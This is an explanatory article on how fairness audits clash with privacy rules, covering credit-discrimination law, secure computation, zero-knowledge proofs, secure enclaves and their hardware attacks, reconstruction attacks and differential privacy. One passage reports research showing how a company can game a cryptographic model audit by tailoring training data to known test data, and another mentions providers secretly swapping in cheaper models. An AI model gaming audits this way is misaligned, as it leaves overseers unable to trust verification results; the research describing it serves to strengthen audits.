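# When One AI Safety Property Needs Information That Another Forbids Collecting

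## What does it mean for one safety property to need what another forbids?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to guarantee that it treats people fairly, keeps their data private, resists theft and misuse, and stays open to inspection. Each of these guarantees is a safety property, in a broad sense of "safety" that includes fairness, privacy, confidentiality and security as well as harmlessness. Showing that a system has one of these properties takes evidence, but a law, contract or promise that protects another property sometimes makes that evidence unavailable.

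A US bank that uses a model to decide who gets a car loan may not discriminate by race. To show that it doesn't, the bank would naturally compare how often the model approves Black and white applicants, but it has no record of who is Black because it may not ask. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's federal rules on credit discrimination (Regulation B), a lender "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. There are exceptions, chiefly for mortgages. *Fair Lending* (2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes both sides of the debate over this ban. The Federal Reserve, which was in charge of Regulation B at the time, argued that the ban makes misuse of the data less likely. Critics replied that it also keeps regulators and researchers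 from finding discrimination, and both arguments still look right.

The legal duty has narrowed since. In April 2026, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau dropped the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the underlying statute creates no liability for disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than another. The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, though, and a model can do that without a race field by inferring race from other data. Comparing outcomes across racial groups is the obvious way to start checking for this.

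### The general pattern

Let x be a table with one row per applicant, showing the applicant's race and the bank's decision. Let f(x) be a fact computed from the table. Here it is the gap in approval rates between groups a and b, which Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, call demographic disparity:

δ(a, b) = P(approved | group a) − P(approved | group b)

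In the general pattern, establishing property A requires f(x), a function of some information x, while property B forbids some party from collecting, keeping, seeing, using or disclosing x. For the bank, A is fairness, and B is the rule that keeps race out of credit files. Race, like sex and disability, is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination.

One safety property needs what another forbids only if no other evidence would do, and sometimes other evidence will. A lender can send in matched pairs of fictitious applicants, which the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* counts as a legitimate self-test. Such tests can catch a loan officer who treats two similar people differently, but they are much less useful for measuring how a model treated thousands of real applicants.

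The other common substitute is a proxy, such as surname and address, from which an analyst estimates the race that nobody recorded. Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved that if one dataset holds the decisions and a separate one links the proxies to race, the true gap generally cannot be determined. Suppose fifty Black and fifty white people apply from one district, and the bank approves fifty of the hundred. Those fifty could be all the white applicants, all the Black applicants, or half of each. The gap could therefore be 100 percentage points in either direction, or zero, and an analyst could not tell which from the bank's files and the census. Better proxies narrow the range of possible gaps, sometimes enough to show which group does worse.

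The obstacle is often less explicit than the ban on asking about race. Data minimisation is the legal principle that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its stated purposes, which may not include checking for discrimination. The Privacy Act of 1974 holds US federal agencies to a version of this principle. When President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served people equitably, 21 of 25 reported substantial problems with data, according to Stanford HAI's *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023). Companies have the same problem. Auditors examine a system against some standard, usually one they did not build themselves. Those writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, report that they often arrive to find a client's data scientists and lawyers already "at a standstill" over how to test for bias.

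### Evidence and outcomes

Much of the literature on clashes between fairness, privacy and accuracy concerns a different problem, which is conflict over outcomes. Suppose the bank adjusts its model until both groups get loans at the same rate, and the adjusted model is worse at predicting who will repay. The bank can measure both fairness and accuracy, but it cannot have as much of each as it would like.

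Privacy and fairness can clash in this way too. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result, and statisticians usually meet it by adding random noise. The noise tends to hurt small groups most. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) gives the example of the 2020 US census, where the error could determine whether a small community gets money for a road or a school. *Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019) simulates using noisy statistics to decide who gets voting-rights benefits, how federal funds are divided, and how many parliamentary seats each region receives.

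In a conflict over evidence, the system may have both properties in full. The bank's model might be perfectly fair and its applicants' privacy intact, but nobody can tell whether the model is fair. A better way of checking can resolve this kind of conflict without weakening either property, whereas a conflict over outcomes forces somebody to decide how much of one good to give up for another. The same measure can cause both kinds of conflict. For example, noise that shifts money away from a small town also makes it harder to find out whether the town gets its fair share.

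### Five kinds of prohibition

A prohibition stops a particular party from doing a particular thing with information, and the ways around it depend on what that thing is, so "privacy forbids it" is too vague. Regulation B, for example, has separate provisions for gathering information and for using it.

Rule-makers often forbid an early step because they fear a later one. Once information changes hands, nothing technical stops the recipient from misusing it, and the law can only punish misuse afterwards. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the copy problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. The Federal Reserve worried that lenders would use race, and it made that harder by forbidding them to ask about it.

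A ban on collecting x is the most drastic kind, because x never enters the organisation's files. The organisation can use a proxy instead, or turn to someone who already holds x or may lawfully ask for it.

A rule against keeping data leaves time to use it before deletion. The same IAPP article describes California's privacy law as requiring businesses to delete sensitive data once they no longer use it. Before deleting, a business can compute f(x) and store the answer, but afterward nobody can repeat the calculation or use the data to answer a new question. Permission to keep data also doesn't imply permission to use it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender may keep information about race that it received without asking, say from a credit bureau, but in general may not use it when judging an application.

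**Seeing.** A ban on seeing information applies to particular people, so an organisation can comply by dividing up the work. The CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall* covers small-business loans, where lenders will have to ask about the owners' race. Employees who decide on an application may not see the answers, but colleagues who take no part in the decision may. If the lender concludes that a decision-maker's job may require access, it can allow it as long as it warns the applicant. The CFPB kept the firewall when it cut back the small-business rule in May 2026 (Moore & Van Allen, *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule*), and lenders must comply from 1 January 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*).

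AI developers restrict access to their models in a similar way. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Outside auditors typically get black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, which covers the weights and internal computations, is much rarer.

Some rules forbid **using** information. Regulation B, for example, states that a lender "shall not consider" race in any aspect of a credit transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The conflict can be resolved by separating decisions from checks. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) says that a model should not consider sensitive attributes when it decides, but that somebody must examine those attributes to check the model. A ban on use leaves the most room for checking but is the hardest to enforce, because it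 is difficult to prove how someone who knew an applicant's race used that knowledge.

**Disclosing.** When a rule restricts disclosing x, its holder can run any check on x and still be unable to convince anyone else of the result. The US Census Bureau, for example, may not release data that identify an individual, though it can publish totals or let a sworn outsider see the data. Sometimes disclosure is penalized rather than banned. A lender's self-test results are privileged, so federal regulators and plaintiffs generally cannot use them to prove a breach of the credit discrimination statute. But under the CFPB's rule, the lender loses that privilege if it volunteers any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, even to prove that it passed. It can show them to a hired auditor without losing the privilege.

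### Three questions that sort the cases

Some of these conflicts are formal, meaning that no possible procedure satisfies both properties as defined. Others are practical, meaning that a procedure is possible but is expensive, inaccurate, not yet built or dependent on trust. We can tell the two kinds apart by asking three questions.

1. Does the check need the records, or only an answer computed from them?
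2. Does the answer itself reveal the forbidden information?
3. Does the prohibition bind everyone, or only one party?

A fairness audit usually needs only the result of a calculation, not the individual records behind it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn compares its ranking systems' treatment of racial groups, although only about 6% of its US members have stated their race. One team holds estimates of race, based largely on surname and location, and another holds the ranking results. The teams exchange encrypted tables, compute weighted sums on the encrypted numbers and decrypt only the totals. This is a form of secure computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. The system is in regular use, so the conflict it addresses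 cannot be a formal contradiction. However, both teams work for LinkedIn, so the system offers little assurance to an outsider who distrusts the company.

Other checks do seem to need the records. Somebody deciding whether a conversation was a novelist's research or a real plan for an attack may have to read it. Trask and colleagues describe a milder version of this conflict, which they call the bundling problem. A doorman checking a driving licence needs to know only that its holder is old enough to come in, but he also sees the name and address. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that would protect the holder's privacy, but the doorman would have no reason to trust it. He needs the rest of the licence only to believe the date, and digital methods can sometimes provide that assurance in another way.

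Hiding the records achieves nothing if the answer reveals them. An approval rate for ten thousand applicants exposes no one, but if a branch had a single Black applicant, the approval rate for Black applicants reveals whether that person was approved. Two totals that are harmless separately can also leak a record. If they differ only in whether they include a given person, subtracting one from the other gives that person's record. LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes partly for this reason.

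The ban on asking about race applies to lenders, so it did not stop the Federal Reserve from studying credit scores and discrimination in 2007, on Congress's instructions. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) recount in *Awareness in Practice* that the Federal Reserve joined race data from the Social Security Administration to a large national sample of credit records, which no lender could have done, and that the work took considerable government time and money. A third party that does the checking ends up knowing more than anyone else, and somebody then has to oversee it, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

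The replies combine as follows.

| What the check needs | Whom the prohibition binds | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that does not reveal the forbidden information | One party or everyone | Practical, if somebody may supply the data in hidden form |
| The records, or an answer that reveals them | One party | Practical: somebody else checks, and the barred party trusts the verdict |
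| The records, or an answer that reveals them | Everyone who could check | Formal |

The car-loan case falls in the top row. The bank needs only a gap between averages, which exposes nobody in a large pool of applicants. The condition in that row matters, though. Kilbertus and colleagues designed a scheme in which applicants split their race into two coded halves, one for the lender and one for a regulator, so that neither can read it unless the two collude. A rule against *learning* an applicant's race would permit this, but a rule against *asking* for it, read literally, would not. If a rule against asking applied to everyone without exception, it could turn a practical conflict into a formal one.

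An example for the bottom row would be a provider that promises that no one but the user will ever learn what the user asked, but also has a duty to report anyone who asks for help building a bomb. Cryptography cannot help, because the report itself is the forbidden disclosure. The provider faces what philosophers call a moral dilemma, two requirements that it cannot meet together. Rewriting the promise to allow such reports would end the conflict, so the exact wording of each property matters a great deal.

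### The cases

Lenders, employers and online platforms have to look for discrimination among people whose race or sex they never recorded. AI providers rely on monitoring, the continuous observation of a system in use, to catch dangerous requests, but they promise some customers not to keep any conversations. In *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026), Anthropic's product counsel Mengyi Xu ranks safety against user privacy among the "hardest questions that we have to grapple with on a daily basis". Outside inspectors may need white-box access to a model whose weights the developer has to protect from theft. Testers have to find out whether a model can produce material that they are not allowed to possess. Websites that must turn children away need to learn visitors' ages, preferably without storing copies of their passports. A company that has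 deleted someone's data on request may need to keep some information about that person to prevent the data from coming back.

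## Can a question be answered without anyone collecting the data?

A very wide class of questions can be answered without anyone collecting the data. In 1986 Andrew Yao showed that two parties can compute a function of their private inputs while learning nothing but the result. A year later Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson extended this to any number of parties. If several people each hold a piece of x, and a computer with all the pieces could calculate f(x), then the holders can calculate f(x) together without anyone assembling x. This result is why the car-loan bank's conflict counts as practical.

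### Splitting a secret in two

The simplest form of secure computation is secret sharing. Suppose three loan applicants each hold a value that is 1 if they belong to group a and got the loan, and 0 otherwise. Their values are 1, 0 and 1. Two separate organisations each run a server. Each applicant sends the first server a random number from 0 to 100, and the second server the number that makes the pair add up to the true value. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so the count starts again from 0 after 100, and 37 + 65 = 102 becomes 1.

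| | True value | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | 14 | 88 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 2 | 30 | 73 |

Each server sums its own column and publishes the total. The two totals add up to 103, which is 2 modulo 101, so two members of the group got loans.

The first server received 37 from the first applicant. If the applicant's value is 1, the other share must be 65, and if it is 0, the other share must be 64. The applicant picked 37 at random, without regard to the true value, so the first server can't tell from it which is right, even with unlimited computing power. But if the people running the two servers combine their shares, they can recover each applicant's value with one addition.

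A second sum counts everyone in group a, which gives the denominator of that group's approval rate. Two more sums give the numerator and denominator for group b, and anyone can calculate the gap δ(a, b) from the four totals.

Adding is easy because each server can do it alone. Multiplying is harder, and an audit may need it, for example when applicants supply their race and the bank supplies its decisions. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of one secret and y₁ and y₂ the shares of another, the product is

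(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

The first server can calculate x₁y₁ and the second x₂y₂, but the two middle terms each mix numbers from both. The servers can compute these with oblivious transfer, in which one party picks an item from another's list without revealing its choice or seeing the other items. Each server ends up with a fresh random share of the product. Once the servers can add and multiply, they can compute anything that a fixed circuit of logic gates can, because for two bits a and b, "a AND b" is ab and "NOT a" is 1 − a.

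The general theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems, of the kind behind public-key encryption, are too hard for any attacker to solve in practice. If most participants are honest, cheaters cannot stop them from getting a correct result. Without an honest majority, the inputs can still stay private, but a cheating participant may quit as soon as it has the result and leave everyone else without one.

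No protocol can stop people from lying about their own data, either. An applicant in the example could send shares that add up to 50, which would make the total wrong, and nobody would know who did it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which participants must prove that their hidden inputs have the right form. That would rule out 50, but not a 1 that should have been a 0. The protocol also doesn't limit what people can infer from the result itself.

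### Measuring pay gaps in Boston

Employers in Boston have used secret sharing on real payrolls for about a decade. In 2013 the city wanted to measure its gender and racial pay gaps from employers' own records, because census figures are self-reported. Many employers supported the idea but feared lawsuits if their payroll data leaked. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the third parties the organisers asked to hold the data had the same fear. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which ran the project, could not proceed until researchers at Boston University proposed a system in which nobody would have to hold the data.

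*Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, who built the system, describes how it works. An employer opens a web page that looks like a spreadsheet and enters total earnings by gender, ethnicity and job level. The browser hides each figure by adding a random number, called a mask, to it. The university receives the masked figures, and the masks are encrypted separately so that only the council can open them. The university adds up the masked figures, the council adds up the masks, and subtracting the council's total from the university's gives the combined payroll. This is the two-server example with the university and the council as the servers.

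In 2017, 114 companies supplied data on 166,705 employees, roughly 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was wider than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the latest round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. The measured gender gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, while the racial gap grew from 27 cents to 31.

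The study has the weaknesses of any voluntary survey, since employers choose whether to join and nobody checks their figures against the payroll. Hiding the data adds others. The council has to settle its questions before each session, which usually lasts two weeks, because it cannot add one later and has no raw records to go back to. Mistakes are also awkward to repair. In a sister project on spending with minority-owned businesses, the software could not handle numbers above 2³² − 1, about 4.3 billion, and one company needed to enter a larger one. Lapets and colleagues rebuilt everybody's shares with a larger modulus without seeing the data, though they learned that this company's figure was above the old limit.

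Massachusetts has since used the same platform for a statewide report on its workforce. Between 30% and 40% of companies took part in the first round, according to Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*, and the system added a little noise to make it harder to identify anyone from the results.

Himmelsbach and colleagues found that in Boston the computing took little effort compared with winning employers over. The project needed two years to get from the idea to the first use. But it only had to compute sums, which need about as little computing as any calculation. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, estimate that training a small image classifier by secure computation, with protection against participants who cheat, might require sending 5 petabytes of data between the participants. The network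 fees alone would be $450,000.

### Proofs about hidden data

Secret sharing suits a group of people who each hold some of the data. Often, though, one company holds all of it, and outsiders have to trust the result it reports. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince them that a statement about its data is true while revealing nothing else.

The company starts by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint of its dataset or its model's weights. Nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprint, and the company cannot later find different contents that match it. Next, the company writes out the calculation it wants to prove as a long list of additions and multiplications. It then has to show that it holds numbers that satisfy every line, without revealing those numbers.

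The proof system encodes the whole list as a polynomial and tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the checker draws the point from p possible values, a false claim passes the test with probability at most d/p. With a degree of one million and a typical p near 2²⁵⁶, that will never happen in practice. Extra random terms keep the tested value from revealing anything about the list.

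Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an early system, ZKAudit, that covers a neural network from training to audit. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Afterwards, anyone can propose an audit function F. The developer computes F on the same data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. Proving a single training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

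The audits were fairly cheap. A check for demographic disparities cost about $108 on a training set of 1,020 photographs. The photographs were of flowers rather than people, but the computation would cost the same for either. The most expensive audit, which involved training a film recommender twice to see how a change would affect its suggestions, cost $8,456.

Later systems handle larger models. *FairZK* (2025) describes a proof of fairness that took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Language models are much larger still, and proofs about them usually cover the more basic fact that a given answer came from the model the company committed to. Xia, Xu and Wang list proving times in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A 2024 system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds on a data-centre graphics chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens (words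 or pieces of words) correctly. FlashProve, from 2026, takes about a fiftieth of the time per parameter and token, according to figures in *Sable* (2026), partly because it runs on a newer chip. The fastest result that Xia and colleagues list is from a company called Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. These systems don't all prove the same thing, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but proving times are clearly falling fast.

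Another way to reduce the computation needed for a proof is to prove less. The system in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves only a random sample of the model's calculations. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song accepts this because the aim is to catch providers that secretly swap in a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the calculations wrong. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is faster still, taking milliseconds where zkLLM took 388 seconds, but each proof exposes some of the model's weights, so it wouldn't suit a developer who has to keep them secret. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that complete zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand, and that sampling makes more sense for a constant stream of requests.

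### Sound proofs about bad data

False data may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose the bank commits to a file in which it has invented its applicants' races. It could then give a flawless proof that approval rates in the file were equal across groups, but the proof would be no evidence that the bank's real approval rates were equal.

Cryptographers know this and usually set it aside. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data among the main limitations of ZKAudit. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that someone has authenticated the dataset, and notes that other work on proofs of training does too. Authentication is possible in principle. If a government agency signed each person's race record, the bank could prove that its file contained only signed records. But the agency would then have to know everyone's race, and the bank would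 have to hold the signed records, which brings back the original conflict.

Real data do not guarantee a sound audit either. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed how a company can pass an audit with a bad model even when every cryptographic step is valid. The company has to know the auditor's test data in advance. It then designs its training data so that a model honestly trained on them does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Luck and colleagues found six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined at least partly open to this attack.

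Their remedy is to test on data independent of both the model and its training set. An auditor can arrange this by making the company commit to its model before the company sees the test data. That should work, but the auditor must not reuse the test data once the company has learned much about them. A fairness audit would therefore need a steady supply of new people whose race or sex somebody knows. Somebody would still have to collect those people's records, though zero-knowledge proofs can keep the records from spreading.

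### Secure enclaves

Cryptographic methods for running a large language model on data the operator isn't allowed to see are still slow. One system covered in *OpenPcc* (2026) keeps the user's text encrypted throughout the calculation and produces about one token every five seconds.

A secure enclave is much faster because it works on ordinary unencrypted data, but does so in a part of the machine that the owner cannot look into. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets gibberish. Users also need to know that they are dealing with a real enclave running the right program, and they find out through remote attestation. In OpenPcc, an openly published design that runs on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, it works like this:

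1. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
2. The program inside the enclave creates a pair of keys. It gives out the public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to it, and keeps the private key that decrypts them.
3. The chips produce a report containing the software fingerprint and a fingerprint of the public key. A verification service, run by Intel in this case, checks the report and signs it.
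4. The user's device checks the signature, compares the software fingerprint with the published one, and makes sure that the report covers the public key it received. If any check fails, the device sends nothing.
5. The device encrypts the user's question so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave runs the model, encrypts the answer and wipes the question from memory.

Without the last check in step 4, an attacker could pass along an enclave's genuine report, substitute a different key and read everything the user sent. Attestation takes about two seconds, but the device can reuse the result for several minutes. In tests with a model of 8 billion parameters, OpenPcc typically added 7% to the wait for the first token and slowed the rest of the answer by about 4%.

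An enclave could also run the bank's audit by taking in the bank's decisions and an agency's race records, releasing the gap in approval rates and erasing the rest. Outside evaluators could use an enclave to test a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see.

Apple and Google already run large services on enclaves, and *OpenPcc* compares their designs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses Apple's own chips and sends requests through an outside relay, which makes it hard to tell who asked what. Apple publishes its server software in a public log, but it doesn't release enough of the source code for outsiders to rebuild that software and confirm that the fingerprints match. Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's enclave technology with Google's own AI chips, and Google publishes neither the software nor its source. OpenPcc is designed to let anyone rebuild its software and compare the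 fingerprints.

Rebuilding matters because a fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what the program does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". An approved program that secretly copied every question to a log would still pass attestation every time, so somebody has to read the code.

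### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on enclaves, which are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). In both, the attacker plugs a small device between a server's memory and the rest of the machine to extract secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data stored in the same place always look the same when encrypted, so an attacker can recognise them when they recur. Chipmakers would have to change the processors to fix this.

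TEE.fail is especially worrying for attestation because, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes, it exposed a key that Intel machines use to certify themselves. An attacker with such a key can vouch for a machine that protects nothing. The same paper reports extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

The 2025 attacks require physical access to the server to install the device, and *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in well-guarded data centres are therefore safer from them. The guards offer less protection against the company that operates the data centre, because they work for that company, and an enclave is meant to keep it out. Attestation identifies the chip and the software but not who has physical control of the machine. For now, anyone who sends data to an enclave is also relying on the operator not to tamper with its own servers.

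### Does this only move the trust somewhere else?

Critics say these tools still require trust, only in different parties. Users of an enclave have to trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware and whoever reviewed the code. Song rejects enclaves for verifying AI services partly for this reason. Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that the university and the council could combine what they hold, so employers in Boston have to trust them not to. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker or a second server, but people still have to trust whoever vouches for the data.

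All of this is true, but it matters a lot who has to be trusted. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, an enclave is valuable because of "what no longer needs to be trusted". A user of an ordinary cloud service has to trust every administrator who can read the server's memory, at the service and at the company that hosts it. With an enclave, the user mostly has to trust a chip maker, which has no particular interest in one person's questions and would lose a lot of business if customers caught it planting a back door.

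The university and the council in Boston depend on their reputations and would risk legal liability if they colluded. A single organisation holding all the payrolls could leak them through one dishonest employee or one break-in. With the data split between two organisations, a thief would have to steal from both. Designers can reduce the risk further by picking parties with opposing interests, such as a lender and its regulator, or by running the two servers on chips from different makers.

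The reply fails when the party people must now trust is the one they distrusted to begin with, as with LinkedIn's two teams. Apple runs its cloud service and also makes and certifies the chips that are supposed to keep Apple out. Its design still protects users from hackers and rogue employees, but it protects them much less from a decision by Apple itself.

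## When does the answer itself reveal what was forbidden?

Even if the car-loan bank runs a flawless secure computation and publishes only that it approved 25 of 50 women, it can still reveal one woman's result. Suppose she later has her record deleted and the bank updates the figure to 24 of 49. Anyone who knows she left can tell that the bank had approved her, because otherwise the new figure would be 25 of 49. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) call the privacy of secure computation "meaningless" when the function being computed reveals the secret.

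This is a differencing attack. Minimum group sizes like LinkedIn's don't stop it, since groups of 50 and 49 are both large enough to meet the minimum. Rounding to the nearest ten would usually hide one person's departure, but here it would make the departure more obvious, because 25 rounds up to 30 and 24 rounds down to 20.

### Rebuilding a table from its totals

An attacker doesn't need anyone to leave. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post signed with six other researchers, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, that each have one brewery and one bottling company. A statistical agency may not publish a single firm's staff numbers, so it publishes only totals that cover two firms. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

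| Published total | Firms covered | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Beer businesses in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 20 |
| Beer businesses in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 30 |
| Breweries in the county | Both breweries | 23 |
| Publicly owned firms | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 35 |

The last two totals add up to 58, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the 30 people who work in South Bend leaves 28, so the North Bend brewery employs 14. The other three firms must then employ 6, 9 and 21.

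It is tempting to think that slightly wrong totals would prevent this. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that often they don't. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result with a dataset of n people, each with one secret bit bⱼ. For the bank's applicants, the bit could be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The attacker knows everything else about these people and can ask counting questions, such as how many brown-haired applicants born in August got a loan, but can't ask about anyone by name. The true answer to a question is

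q = φ(z₁)b₁ + φ(z₂)b₂ + … + φ(zₙ)bₙ

where φ(zⱼ) is 1 if person j's known traits zⱼ fit the description and 0 if they don't. Each published answer may be wrong by up to αn people. Dinur and Nissim's first theorem is that an attacker who asks 2ⁿ questions, one for every possible subset of the people, can recover all but 4αn of the secret bits. If the answers are off by as much as 5% of n, the attacker still gets at least 80% of the bits right.

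The attacker picks any list of guesses that fits every published answer to within αn. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Suppose the chosen list is wrong for more than 4αn people. Then more than 2αn of the mistakes must go the same way, such as guessing "refused" for people who got loans. One of the questions covered exactly those people. Its true answer is more than 2αn, but under the guesses it would be zero. Both numbers must lie within αn of the same published answer, so they can differ by at most 2αn. This is a contradiction, so the chosen list is wrong for at most 4αn people.

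Nobody can ask 2ⁿ questions about a large dataset, and even the 50 women would require about a million billion. The attack in Dinur and Nissim's second theorem uses only a number of random questions proportional to n, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the guesses quickly. This attack recovers all but about α²n² of the bits, up to a constant factor, so it works only if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for a dataset of 10,000 people.

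Such attacks also work in practice. Researchers used one on Diffix, a commercial system built to answer questions about confidential data safely. The US Census Bureau ran a much larger demonstration in 2018, and the results led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

A basic fairness audit carries less risk because it needs so few queries. Counts of approvals and refusals by sex form a histogram, and Cohen and colleagues note that an agency can protect people in histograms with errors much smaller than √n. The risk grows when an auditor finds a gap and tries to explain it, which may require breaking the data down by branch, age, income and postcode. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a method can prevent reconstruction without protecting privacy. If a bank discarded a random half of its records and answered from the rest, nobody could rebuild the full table, but everyone in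 the remaining half could be exposed.

### Why nobody can promise to reveal nothing

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a privacy standard under which access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) contains the first published proof that no useful database can meet a formal version of this standard.

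Dwork and Naor illustrate the problem with an example about the radio host Terry Gross. Suppose that people's exact heights are private, that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and that somebody already knows Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little on its own, but combined with the database it gives Gross's height. This is true even if Gross was never in the database, so removing her record or letting her opt out would not protect her.

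The general proof works for almost any secret. The published statistics must contain something that readers couldn't have guessed, or there would be no point in publishing them. Someone who knows the data can turn this unpredictable part into a string of random-looking bits, r, and use it as a key to scramble a secret y:

z = y ⊕ r

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of y where r has a 1. Until the statistics are published, z is gibberish. Anyone holding z can then use them to work out r and unscramble y. A more elaborate version of the proof covers approximate statistics.

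Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived". Whoever makes z must already know the secret and could just leak it. But the problem also arises without an attacker. Suppose the bank's audit shows that it refused 95% of applicants from one district. A neighbour who knows that someone there applied will guess that the bank refused them, and will probably be right. This inference follows from the finding that the audit was meant to produce, so a rule that forbade the inference would forbid the audit. An encrypted message can be both useful and secret because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but with published statistics the recipient and the eavesdropper may be the same person.

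Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore replaced the absolute standard with a relative one. It allows a publication to harm someone, as long as the harm would have been almost as likely without that person's record.

### Differential privacy

Let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised method K has ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

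Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The inequality must also hold with D₁ and D₂ swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy. One person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 11% at ε = 0.1, and by at most 65% at ε = 0.5. If an insurer that consults the published results would have a 10% chance of refusing to cover Gross when her record is left out, including the record could raise that chance to at most 16.5% at ε = 0.5.

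Privacy losses add up, so a second publication about the same people, also at ε = 0.5, brings the total to 1. A family of c people gets a weaker bound, e^(cε), for their joint records, and for a large group the guarantee almost disappears. Dwork and Naor intended this, since the purpose of statistics is to reveal facts about large groups.

The usual way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism, which Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, sets out step by step. First, work out the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person can change the true answer. For a count, Δ = 1. Then add a random number η drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε, which has density

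p(η) = (1/2b) × e^(−|η|/b)

This curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls symmetrically on both sides. Suppose the bank publishes 27. If it approved 25 women, the noise was 2, and if it approved 24, the noise was 3. Changing the noise by one person changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε, which is what the definition allows. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε people, however large the group.

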